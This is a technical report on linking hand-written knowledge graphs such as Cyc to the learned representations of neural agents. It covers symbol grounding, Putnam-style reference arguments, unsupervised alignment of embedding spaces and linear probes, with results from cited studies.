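# Grounding a hand-built knowledge graph in a neural agent's learned representations

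## What a hand-built knowledge graph is and why anyone would attach it to a neural agent

A knowledge graph is a set of named concepts and entities joined by labelled relations. Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph are large examples. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that both mostly record relations among particular people, places and organisations. Other graphs hold general knowledge, such as that a knife is for cutting. This report covers graphs that people write or curate by hand, so that each symbol has a name a reader can understand.

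A neural agent is a system that chooses its actions with a trained neural network, whose internal workings are not labeled with named concepts. Some researchers have therefore tried to attach a hand-built knowledge graph to the agent. People write down the graph's concepts, the network handles perception, and another component links each concept to something the network has learned. Any problems with this approach lie in the linking component.

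### A graph for one junction

A hand-built graph for a car approaching a junction with a traffic light might use five symbols: `pedestrian`, `red_light`, `green_light`, `stop` and `go`. Each is a typed predicate, meaning a true-or-false property or relation whose arguments must belong to stated classes. Here every predicate takes one argument, a scene, which is the view from the car at one moment. So `pedestrian(s)` is true when somebody is crossing in front of the car in scene *s*, and `stop(s)` is true when the car ought to stop. Since the argument is always the same scene, it can be left out. Types matter more in larger graphs. For example, the arguments of `holding(robot, object)` can be a robot and a cup in that order, but reversing them makes the statement ill-formed rather than false.

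The graph also needs axioms, general statements that constrain its symbols. "Every pedestrian is a person" is one, and a graph usually stores it as an "is-a" link between two nodes. The junction needs four more:

1. If `pedestrian` or `red_light` holds, then `stop` holds.
2. If `green_light` holds and `pedestrian` does not, then `go` holds.
3. Exactly one of `red_light` and `green_light` holds (the light works, and amber is left out).
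4. `stop` and `go` never hold together.

The classes, relations and axioms make up the graph's ontology. An inference layer is the part of a hybrid system that derives answers by applying the graph's rules to symbols. If `pedestrian` and `green_light` are true in a scene and `red_light` is false, the layer derives `stop` from the first axiom. Anyone can check this step, and if the car behaves badly, a person can read which axiom fired and change it.

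### What the agent has instead

The car's neural network has an encoder *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a camera image, and returns a vector of activations *z* = *f*(*x*), called the representation, which is often thousands of numbers long. A policy network takes *z* and picks an action, such as braking. Some agents also have a learned world model, which predicts the next representation from the current one and a proposed action, so that the agent can try out plans before acting. Training adjusts all these parts to raise a score, such as how closely the car's choices match a good driver's. Unlike the nodes of a hand-built knowledge graph, the coordinates of *z* are not given names. One coordinate may rise when a person steps off the kerb, or it may respond to some mixture of people, wet tarmac and dusk.

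The grounding map is the function that bridges the gap. Given the network's representation, or sometimes the raw input, it returns which of the graph's symbols apply. For the junction it has to supply three truth values, since the inference layer derives the other two:

*x* → *z* = *f*(*x*) → *g*(*z*) = (`pedestrian`, `red_light`, `green_light`) → `stop` or `go`

A designer can put *g* in the control path, so that the car acts on what the inference layer derives, or use *g* only to report on a policy network that chooses actions by itself. The intended concepts, written *g*\*(*x*), are the truth values that the graph's builders would assign to the scene *x*, given what they mean by their symbols. In either use, the grounding map is right if *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*\*(*x*) for every scene the car might meet. Nobody can write *g*\* as a formula over pixels, which is largely why the network is needed.

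### Names that carry no meaning for the program

Naming a symbol `pedestrian` does not ground it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized this kind of naming in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which coined the phrase "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the passage. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

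McDermott also criticized knowledge graphs, which were then called semantic networks. At the time, their builders had no agreed theory of what an arc between two nodes asserted. McDermott spent three pages on abuses of the is-a link alone. Ireson-Paine, in a summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recommended those pages 33 years later to anyone modelling the world with such links. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, retells the main example, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If the second symbol is renamed G1073, the entry looks much less impressive. Yudkowsky adds that if every suggestive name were replaced with a random one, no reader could work out whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

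The junction graph fails this test. Its first axiom becomes "if G1 or G2 holds, then G4 holds", and the inference layer derives exactly what it derived before, because the English names were only there for human readers. A graph with a million axioms has far more structure than one with four, so it rules out more interpretations of its symbols, but a longer list of names doesn't add to that structure.

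The usual name for this difficulty comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), which asks how the interpretation of a symbol system could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. The objection is still raised against logical approaches to meaning; *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) phrases it as the question of where, in all the symbols, the meaning is.

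Harnad's problem resembles John Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions, but it is narrower. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's argument targeted neural networks as well as symbolic AI, while Harnad's problem concerned only symbolic AI, and Harnad thought it could be solved.

His solution was a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system, and it helps explain the systems people build now. The network receives sensory input and feedback on the correct name, and adjusts its weights until it finds the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. It learns to detect stripes the same way. The symbolic part can then define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and the new symbol inherits its connection to the world from those two, so someone who had never seen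 a zebra could recognise one.

The same method seems to suit the junction, with pedestrians in place of horses. But Harnad called the hope that symbolic work from the top would meet sensory work from the bottom "hopelessly modular", and held that the symbols had to develop from the categories the system had learned. Someone who writes the graph first and then looks inside a network for matching features is doing roughly what he advised against.

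It is less clear how much this should worry an engineer. Harnad conceded in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, and that if ungrounded symbols perform well enough for AI's purposes, nobody need demand more of them. An operator, the person or organisation whose concepts the agent is meant to follow, can likewise accept symbols whose meaning comes from the people who interpret them. But the operator needs `pedestrian` to be connected to the category they had in mind, not just to some category that is useful to the network. Harnad's problem does not quite include this requirement, because a system could be thoroughly grounded in categories that are not ours.

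### Cyc

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984, is the most ambitious attempt to write general knowledge down by hand. By 1995, the project had taken a person-century of work, and its staff had entered about a million axioms built from about a hundred thousand basic concepts (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). The axioms typically state things nobody bothers to print because every reader already knows them, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

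Lenat did it this way because he thought machines could not learn such facts from text without already having many of them. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" means the police from knowing about police and demonstrators. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat thought statistics about words would not settle such cases, so people would have to supply the first million axioms before machine learning could take over. He turned out to be wrong about this. Language models learned from text at a scale he did not foresee, and they resolve pronouns like these without hand-written axioms.

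Cyc's developers ran into problems that bear on any attempt to use a knowledge graph. Simple links between two nodes were awkward for expressing a relation like "between", which involves three things, or statements about what somebody believes, so the project moved to a richer logical language. Most of the axioms also turned out to hold only by default. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore files each assertion under one or more contexts, which record the assumptions the assertion depends on.

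One of the applications Lenat described for Cyc is a small grounding task. Given an unfamiliar database with a column headed INC, Cyc was to infer what the heading meant there, and might ask the user to confirm. The heading was already a symbol and the user could say what it stood for, whereas a coordinate in a neural network's representation has no author who could explain it.

Cyc continues, but most of it is closed. Chaudhri and colleagues, reporting on a 2025 workshop of more than fifty researchers, describe its open version as a small fraction of the whole. They want a new public resource of curated knowledge that people can inspect and verify, for use alongside language models, whose knowledge is enormous but implicit and has no formal guarantees. Robotics is one of their two running examples of a field that needs such a resource, because each project now builds its own knowledge about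 the world.

### The case for using a graph to read an AI

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggested a different use for Cyc, as an aid to interpreting trained models. He imagined future interpretability tools as an interface with the trained model on one side and something people can read on the other. Cyc looked to him like a good candidate for the readable side because people had written all of it. He proposed paying Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, to release it in full, at a price he guessed would run to eight figures. He did not think Cyc was a route to AGI, and said he was no expert on Cyc.

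The obvious alternative is ordinary language, which is also readable. Byrnes objected that words are ambiguous, whereas Cyc, as he understood it, has a separate symbol for each sense of a word, even when there are dozens. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", which use the same verb for two different relations. A graph can have a predicate for each relation, though Chaudhri and colleagues list choosing the right predicate for a given sentence among the unsolved problems. Byrnes also hoped that Cyc's millions of facts would help match its symbols to the model's learned representations, since one could check whether the model agreed with those facts once the two were linked. He did not want to overstate his case, and suggested that people might build both kinds of interface.

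One respondent thought the money would be better spent on existing models, because researchers had already extracted common-sense knowledge graphs from language models and a hand-built database from the 1980s might add little. Byrnes didn't mind where the knowledge came from, but he was puzzled about how a graph generated by an algorithm would end up with clear, unambiguous labels on its nodes, which he called "really the key ingredient". He had assumed that people would have to write hundreds of thousands of these labels, as fine-grained as "friend-in-the-Quaker-sense".

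The respondent has the stronger argument about effort, since a current language model can write a precise gloss for any sense of "friend". But this only reduces the work of writing the human-readable side of the interface. Whether a person or a model writes a label, it still has to be attached to the right representation in the agent.

Byrnes has since marked the 2021 proposal as badly out of date, and he revised the idea in January 2026. He now proposes building the biggest and best open, human-legible world model that people can manage, using machine learning if that is cheaper, and not necessarily basing it on Cyc. He gives this programme three stars out of five. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that, even if a superb model of this kind were available, AGI programmers would not use it or would gain only marginally over using a mediocre one. On the same list, he gives five stars to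 the problem of proving anything at all about what the entries mean in a world model that an AI has learned from scratch. He says he does not know how to do this and that it may be intractable.

### The identification problem

Writing `pedestrian` in a graph is easy. The two ratings suggest that the difficulty lies in finding which feature of the agent's representation corresponds to the operator's concept of a pedestrian when several candidates fit the evidence. This is the identification problem. Harnad already allows for it in his account of how a network learns a category, where he writes that the features the network finds "provisionally" resolve the confusions among the examples it has met. If every pedestrian in the training images was on a zebra crossing, a detector for people and a detector for people on zebra crossings would perform identically on those images.

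More data of the same kind may not help, as the junction example shows. Suppose that *g* turns on `red_light` whenever a person is crossing, `green_light` whenever nobody is, and `pedestrian` whenever the light is red. All three symbols are tied to the wrong conditions. If a person crosses while the light is green, only `red_light` comes on, and the inference layer correctly derives `stop`. If the light is red and the road is empty, `pedestrian` and `green_light` come on, and the answer is again `stop`. The car also stops when a person crosses on red, and it goes when the road is empty and the light is green. The car is therefore right in all four possible cases, and no axiom is ever violated, so an operator who judged *g* only by the car's decisions would not find the fault. It would show if somebody added a rule to sound the horn for pedestrians, because the car would sound it whenever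 the light was red, whether or not anyone was crossing, and never when a person crossed on green.

A grounding map is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would rule out every other candidate. The intended map is not identifiable here, where the only evidence is the four axioms and the correct choice between `stop` and `go`. Other evidence, such as images in which a person has marked the pedestrians, might identify it, but would require some of the manual work that the graph was meant to save.

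A hand-built graph was attractive because its symbols already have defined meanings, so an operator would not have to guess what each of a network's features stands for. That benefit depends on whether the operator can realistically gather enough evidence to establish the grounding map, which links the symbols to the features. If so, the graph gives people a reliable way to read an agent, and perhaps to constrain it. Otherwise, the operator is still guessing, and the graph's clear names make a wrong guess harder to notice.

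## How far the graph's own facts settle what its symbols refer to

Byrnes's check is whether a model endorses Cyc's facts once the two are linked, and it needs no labelled examples. He would take a pass as a good sign that the links are right, and a failure in some area as a reason to investigate that area. He left open how researchers would present the facts to the model.

A neural network does not contain the symbol `pedestrian`, so to check whether it has learned that `pedestrian` implies `stop`, a researcher must first map both symbols to features. Suppose the grounding map ties `pedestrian` to feature 212 and `stop` to feature 90. The researcher then checks whether feature 90 is active whenever feature 212 is. If feature 212 actually responds to red lights, the check still passes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network links pedestrians to stopping. The check can't validate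 the grounding map because it assumes the map is correct. With a language model, the researcher could ask in English instead, but a good answer would show only that the model uses the English word correctly, not that feature 212 has anything to do with pedestrians.

A failed check is also hard to interpret. The link may be wrong, the link may be right but the model wrong, or the fact may be one of the many in Cyc that hold only by default.

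Passing a check against the graph's axioms proves that the linked features are related to one another as the axioms require. This is stronger evidence that the links are correct when fewer wrong links would also have passed, and for a small graph those wrong links can be counted.

### Counting the links that pass

Logicians call an assignment of meanings to symbols an interpretation. It consists of a set of things and, for each predicate, the members of that set for which the predicate is true. At the junction the things are scenes, so an interpretation assigns a set of scenes to each of the five symbols. Every grounding map supplies an interpretation, and the map passes the endorsement test if all the axioms are true in that interpretation.

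The four axioms place no restriction on which scenes count as `pedestrian` or `red_light`. For any set of scenes *P* for `pedestrian` and any set *R* for `red_light`, all four axioms are true if `green_light` holds in the scenes outside *R*, `stop` holds in the scenes in *P* or *R* or both, and `go` holds in the rest. With ten scenes, there are 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to choose the two sets, and all of them satisfy the axioms, even if *P* is unrelated to pedestrians, such as the set of scenes photographed on a Tuesday. Requiring `stop` to match correct driving decisions lowers the number, but the miswired car still meets that requirement and satisfies the axioms.

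That car exploits a symmetry in the graph. An automorphism is a way of exchanging a graph's symbols among themselves that leaves its set of facts unchanged. Axiom 3 makes `green_light` just another way of writing "not `red_light`", so the junction graph reduces to two lines:

- `stop` holds exactly when `pedestrian` or `red_light` holds.
- `go` holds exactly when neither of them holds.

Swapping `pedestrian` and `red_light` leaves the meaning of both lines unchanged. So for any link that satisfies the graph, exchanging the features of these two symbols gives another link that also satisfies it, and checking facts cannot distinguish the two links. The same holds for any automorphism π of the graph. After the exchange π, an axiom *A* is true exactly when π(*A*) was true before it, and π(*A*) is already one of the graph's axioms.

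The natural remedy is to add facts. We can add the symbols `person`, which holds when a person is in view, and `device`, which holds when a machine is, along with the axioms that `pedestrian` implies `person` and `red_light` implies `device`. Exchanging `pedestrian` and `red_light` now breaks both new axioms, but they hold again if `person` and `device` are exchanged at the same time.

So the new facts help only if something else has already grounded `person` or `device`. Suppose the operator has a trusted person detector. The miswired car turns on `pedestrian` at every red light, even on an empty road. The axiom then implies that a person is in view, but the detector finds nobody, which reveals the fault. But the detector came from outside the graph, and it doesn't fully settle what `pedestrian` refers to, because a link that turns on the symbol for people waiting at the kerb would also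 satisfy the axiom.

Adding that people are living things and devices are artefacts doesn't solve the problem, because the symbols for living things and artefacts can be swapped too. The swap fails only when the two branches differ in shape, for example if the graph has `driver` as a second kind of person but no second kind of device. A graph whose only automorphism leaves everything in place is called rigid. But rigidity only rules out exchanges among the graph's own symbols. The symbols could still attach to many other features of the network, and two arguments from twentieth-century philosophy bear on how many of these would fit.

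### Newman and Putnam

Bertrand Russell held in the 1920s that perception tells us only the structure of the external world. We know that its parts stand in certain patterns of relations, but not what the parts or the relations are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this leaves us knowing almost nothing. His argument goes roughly like this:

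1. On Russell's view, what we know has the form "some relation with structure *W* holds among the things in the world".
2. Two relations have the same structure if their members pair off one to one so that the first relation holds between two things exactly when the second holds between their partners.
3. Any collection of pairs counts as a relation.
4. Given enough things, one can therefore always construct a relation with structure *W*. Draw *W* as dots and arrows, assign a thing to each dot in any order, and let the relation hold wherever there is an arrow.
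5. So the supposed knowledge amounts to the claim that the world contains enough things.

As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains the consequence, the number of things is all that remains for observation to discover.

The same argument applies if we replace the things in the world with a network's activation vectors. If a link may use any set of vectors, then finding a way to attach the graph that makes all its facts true tells an operator little more than that the network has enough distinct states, because a family tree of an invented country's kings could be attached just as well.

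The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which a defender of Russell can reject. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that someone with Russell's view can escape the conclusion by taking relations "in intension", which means identifying a relation by what it is instead of by a list of the pairs it holds between. Newman anticipated something like this. Anyone who says that only some relations count has to say which ones, and Newman thought they would end up sorting relations into important and trivial ones, a distinction he considered much harder to defend.

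Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from the 1970s and 1980s, reaches a similar result about words. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives the example of "cat", which on a suitable reinterpretation might apply to cherries. Step by step:

1. Start with the interpretation we believe is right, under which the sentences we accept are true.
2. Choose any rearrangement of the objects in the world, such as one that sends cats to cherries.
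3. Reinterpret all words to match. "Cat" now applies to whatever the rearrangement sends cats to, and "sits on" holds between two things if it used to hold between the things they replaced.
4. Every sentence keeps its truth value, because all the words moved together.
5. Nothing fixes what words refer to except the truth of the sentences we accept.
6. So nothing makes "cat" refer to cats instead of cherries.

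Putnam thought the conclusion was absurd and took it as a reason to reject metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our minds and that our words refer to its parts.

The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always distinguished operational constraints on reference, which come from what we observe, from theoretical constraints, which are sentences whose truth we hold fixed. Theoretical constraints do little by themselves to settle reference, and a hand-built graph on its own consists entirely of them.

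Putnam's rearrangement works even if the graph is rigid. Exchanging `pedestrian` and `red_light` required a symmetry in the graph, but Putnam rearranges the scenes and reinterprets every symbol to match, which works for any graph of any size. Going from four axioms to a million rules out many interpretations, but not the ones this rearrangement produces.

One might answer that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to say it. Putnam replied that the rearrangement reinterprets the word "cause" too. David Lewis thought this reply missed the point.

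### Natural candidates

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis rejected step 5. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that this makes them better candidates for what a word refers to. Being a cat is a fairly natural property, unlike being whatever a given rearrangement sends cats to. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making our sentences true with assigning natural properties to our words. Putnam could not dismiss this constraint by reinterpreting the word "natural", because an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint whether or not our theory contains a sentence stating it.

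An operator can apply this idea in practice by restricting the candidate referents from outside the graph, for instance by allowing only features that a linear function can read from the representation. That excludes the Tuesday scenes and most of the arbitrary sets that Newman and Putnam rely on. Adding an axiom that `pedestrian` is a natural property would not help, since `natural` would be one more symbol to ground.

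Limiting a symbol's possible referents to features that come naturally to the network helps only if the intended concept is among them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives a reason to expect that it will be. Most details of any part of the world have no effect far away. For example, the temperature and pressure of a room's air affect things outside the room, but the position of each molecule has almost no effect. The hypothesis is that a wide range of learners, including people and neural networks, end up with concepts that correspond to summaries like temperature and pressure. If so, the features that come naturally to a network will largely be ones that come naturally to us.

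Even if this is true, it doesn't solve the problem of the swapped junction. People crossing the road and red lights are both natural categories, so naturalness gives no reason to attach the name `pedestrian` to one rather than the other. "A person on a zebra crossing" is also a fairly natural category. Naturalness rules out absurd candidates, but plausible ones are more likely to mislead an operator.

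The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a related conjecture that is easier to test. It holds that networks trained on different data, even images and text, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations can't converge to reality, because reality is not itself a representation. That seems a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't affect the claim that the networks become similar to each other. If two networks arrange the same things in the same way, it might be possible to match them by the arrangement alone, without anyone specifying which item corresponds to which.

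### Matching by structure alone

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, examined whether the arrangement contains enough information for this. They took concepts that occur in text, in labelled photographs and in labelled sound clips, and gave each concept a vector based on what it tends to appear alongside. Every medium then yields a table of similarities between all pairs of concepts. For a proposed match between two media, they lined up the tables and computed the rank correlation between them as a score. They sampled up to 10,000 matches at each level of accuracy to see whether more accurate matches scored higher. For text and images, the answer depended heavily on the number of concepts:

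| Concepts | Possible one-to-one matches | Similarities in each table | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 45 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 435 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 4,950 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 3.1 × 10⁶¹⁴ | 44,850 | 0.98 |

In a larger set, each concept has a more distinctive pattern of similarities to the others. The exceptions are again sets with automorphisms, where concepts can be rearranged without changing the similarities. Swapping the concepts in a set of two leaves their one similarity unchanged, and if all concepts in a set are equally similar, no match is better than any other.

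Even with a correlation of 0.98, the best-scoring match can be wrong. Roads and Love sampled matches and did not search for the best one. They found that swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as two fruits, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds. Some wrong matches scored higher than the right one, especially in small sets. An operator therefore has more reason to worry that `pedestrian` will be matched to cyclists than to traffic cones.

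Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, represented each class of pictures by the average of its image vectors and each class name by the average of several text vectors. They then searched for the pairing of classes with names that made the two tables of similarities differ least. With the best image models, this matched up to eight of ten classes correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and all ten on a similar collection, where guessing would get one right on average. Pairings that were nearly optimal by this measure often had low accuracy. In one comparison on ten classes, a search method that got stuck in local optima averaged 38% accuracy, while methods that always found the best pairing averaged 100%.

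Accuracy fell with larger sets. Good matches came mostly from sets of fewer than 40 classes, and the researchers had used the true correspondence to select classes that the image and text models represented alike. This result is compatible with Roads and Love's, though the two look opposed. More classes provide more information, but they also add finer distinctions on which images and text disagree, and they make the search much harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers also had an algorithm group the CIFAR-10 pictures, so that the method used no labels. The best combination of models then classified 51.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

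Results are better when both networks handle the same kind of data. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates between text embedding models, networks that turn a passage into a vector. They trained it on a million vectors from one model and a million from another, with no passage in common. Training favoured translations that a second network could not distinguish from genuine vectors, that preserved the similarities between passages, and that returned to the original vector when translated back. Among 8,192 candidates, the one nearest the translated vector was correct for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a similar result for brain scans, in which rotating one person's data aligned it with another's without any paired samples.

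vec2vec was not reliable, however. For two text models with unrelated architectures, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones, and the headline figures come from the best of several runs. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. On medical records, which differ from the training text, it fell as low as 1% for some pairs. When Jha and colleagues cut the supply of vectors on one side from a million to 10,000, accuracy dropped to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%.

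Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to individual images and captions in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. They first match clusters of images to clusters of captions, then alternate between pairing individual items and rotating one space onto the other. They measure error as the fraction of captions that rank above the correct one for an image. The error averaged 0.154 across 21 pairs of models, which would put about 1,540 of 10,000 captions above the correct one. Chance is 0.5, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–caption pairs, scores 0.0006. The matched captions usually describe the right type of scene but get the details wrong.

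The method of Schnaus and colleagues works better when the two spaces have similar geometry, but the usual measures of similarity need paired data. They write that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. An operator aligning the graph with an agent's representations would have the same problem, because the aim is to do it without paired data.

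Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, repeated the experiment, and the method failed in 68 of 105 attempts, where failure meant an error above 0.05. They then ran several image models on the same pictures and several text models on the same texts, pooled the vectors on each side, and fitted one map between the two pools. This worked in all 105 cases, with an average error of 0.0099, compared with 0.0036 for maps fitted to true pairs. So images and text share more structure than any one pair of models shows.

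On radiology images and on molecules, though, the pooled method did no better than chance, and its score was higher for those useless maps than for maps fitted to true pairs. More searching cannot help there, because the map that fits the structure best is wrong. Yin and colleagues partly guard against this by checking whether separately fitted maps between other models agree on the matches. On ordinary photographs, this check ranked a successful map above a failed one about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the score itself. But a cutoff they chose on those photographs wrongly flagged 13 of 20 good maps on another collection.

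*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that the gap between images and text will remain at every scale, because the two carry different information and no adapter can restore what one of them lacks. It calls existing image and text representations linearly unalignable, which is too strong for coarse matching, given how well Yin and colleagues' linear maps do with true pairs. But the same maps rank a correct caption first for only 36% of images in a retrieval test, so the claim probably holds for much of the finer detail.

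### Why a sparse graph constrains a match less

These experiments all matched one set of learned vectors to another. A hand-built graph supplies far less information. Picking one complete one-to-one matching takes about 22 bits for ten concepts and about 2,040 bits for 300. A table of similarities among 300 concepts has 44,850 entries, of which at most 15,000 are independent because Roads and Love's image vectors have 50 coordinates each. That leaves plenty of information to compensate for noise, and small differences between similarities can break ties.

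Cyc, by contrast, had about ten axioms per concept in 1995, when a table of similarities among its hundred thousand concepts would have had about five billion entries. A graph may also contain far less than the average about a particular concept. If ten breeds of dog appear in it only as kinds of dog, their names can be rearranged in 3.6 million ways without changing any of its facts. Similarities would normally distinguish the breeds, because a husky is more like a wolf than a poodle is, both in photographs and in text. Missing links in the graph don't help much, since a link may be missing only because nobody added it.

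*Appendix to a Safe Path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes looking for a common-sense dataset inside an AI's knowledge by matching part of one graph to part of another. Its author worries that the search could take too long, and that the AI's knowledge might not be in a format the search can read. Both are serious problems, but even a perfect search could return an enormous number of equally good matches if the graph is sparse.

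An operator could make up for the graph's sparseness by running a text embedding model on its labels and definitions. This would give a similarity for every pair of symbols, which the operator could try to match to the agent's representation. This might work coarsely for an agent that has encountered a broad range of scenes, though Yin and colleagues found that success depends on the two sides covering similar subject matter. But most of the information used to find the agent's representation of a pedestrian, for example, would come from the text model's representation of one, and little from the axioms that people wrote.

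## Finding the graph's concepts in a network that is already trained

Structure alone leaves too many possible matches, so researchers usually also use labelled examples to connect a graph to a trained network. They can start with a symbol such as `pedestrian` and search the network for something that tracks it, or start with a neuron and search the graph for a symbol that describes it, and neither approach changes the network.

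### From a symbol to a feature

The standard tool for starting with a symbol is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one concept from a network's representation. To build one for `pedestrian`, the operator collects images, marks each with *y* = 1 if somebody is crossing and *y* = 0 if nobody is, and runs them through the network to get their representations *z*. The simplest probe is linear:

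*p*(*z*) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

The vector *w* has one weight for each coordinate of *z*, *b* is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so one can read *p*(*z*) as the probability that somebody is crossing. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the labelled images:

*L*(*w*, *b*) = −Σ [ *y* log *p*(*z*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*z*)) ]

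The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to scenes with pedestrians and low ones to the rest. The probe turns the symbol on when *p*(*z*) is above 0.5, so it works if a flat surface in the representation space separates scenes with pedestrians from those without. The operator then measures the probe's accuracy on images not used in training. Training one probe for each symbol produces a complete grounding map.

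De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, connected classifiers of this sort, which they call mapping networks, to an ontology and a reasoner. Three image classifiers, each trained on 25,000 simplified drawings of trains, learned to recognise three invented types of train, A, B and C, with about 99% accuracy. The ontology defines these types through simpler concepts. For instance, a passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside, and a train is of type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train. The image classifiers learned only from the type labels, without access to the ontology.

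For each of 11 concepts in the ontology, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained mapping networks on 800 labelled drawings, used 200 more for validation, and tested on another 1,000. The input was the roughly 10,500 activations in the last part of the classifier. They tried both a single neuron, which is the linear probe above, and a small network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. For each classifier, they then took the four relevant concepts that the mapping networks identified most accurately. Accuracy in these twelve cases ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. When labels were scarce, the mapping networks usually did better than new image classifiers trained to recognise the same concept from the drawings.

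A search that repeatedly discarded the least useful activations kept about 5% of them on average, with similar accuracy. For "war train" in the type A classifier, four of the 10,480 activations were enough for 99.3% accuracy.

The researchers expected a concept to be readable if it was relevant to the classifier's task. Roughly, one concept is relevant to another if, in some situation, learning that the first applies lets you infer the second. At the junction, for example, `red_light` is relevant to `stop`. The expectation mostly held for the trains, and the mapping networks could not read open-roofed cars, which are irrelevant to all three types, from any of the classifiers. But they could read "long train" from the type C classifier, even though it is not relevant to type C. Most of the type C drawings happened to show long trains, so the classifier had learned a property that only correlated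 with the one it was supposed to learn.

The reasoner takes the mapping networks' outputs as facts. Suppose the classifier outputs type B, and the mapping networks detect a long train and a freight train but no passenger train. The reasoner then searches for a justification, which is a smallest set of facts and axioms that implies type B. Here it uses the axioms that a long train that is also a freight train is a long freight train, and that long freight trains are of type B. In tests on 1,000 drawings per classifier, every justification used only correctly identified concepts in 85.5% of drawings for type A, 94.2% for type B and 90.6% for type C.

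"Correct" here means that the concepts apply to the drawing, even if the classifier reached its answer some other way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge this, and compare the justifications to those of a person who makes a choice and rationalises it only when asked.

### What high accuracy leaves open

Suppose an operator tests a `pedestrian` probe on 1,000 images. Somebody is crossing in 500 of them, on a zebra crossing in 470 and elsewhere in 30. A probe that actually detected "a person on a zebra crossing" would be right on 970 images. Its 97% accuracy would be about the average of the twelve mapping networks, but it would miss everyone crossing elsewhere, where drivers least expect them.

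If a probe perfectly detects a rival concept *C*′ instead of the intended concept *C*, its accuracy on *C* equals the share of test images on which *C* and *C*′ agree. More images from the same streets would give a more precise estimate of this share but wouldn't change it. The training loss also doesn't distinguish the two concepts when both have the same labels.

The obvious remedy is to add images that show one concept without the other, such as people crossing a road with no markings. This works only for rival concepts that somebody has thought of. The probe could also be detecting "a person in daylight" or "a person taller than a bollard", and the operator can't tell from the accuracy figure which rivals to test.

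De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for spurious correlations by covering parts of each drawing with a grey square and recording when a mapping network's output changed. For example, the output for "passenger car" dropped when the square covered the wagon with a circle in it. They made 1,200 maps of these changes and, judging by eye, could make sense of the result for 94% of the images. This is good evidence that the mapping networks don't rely on something elsewhere in the picture. The method would not help with the zebra crossing, because the person is standing on it and one grey square covers both.

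A probe can also succeed by learning a concept that the network never represented. With 10,480 activations and only 800 training images, even a linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of the training set. Testing on new images partly guards against this, but not if they share recognisable details with the training images.

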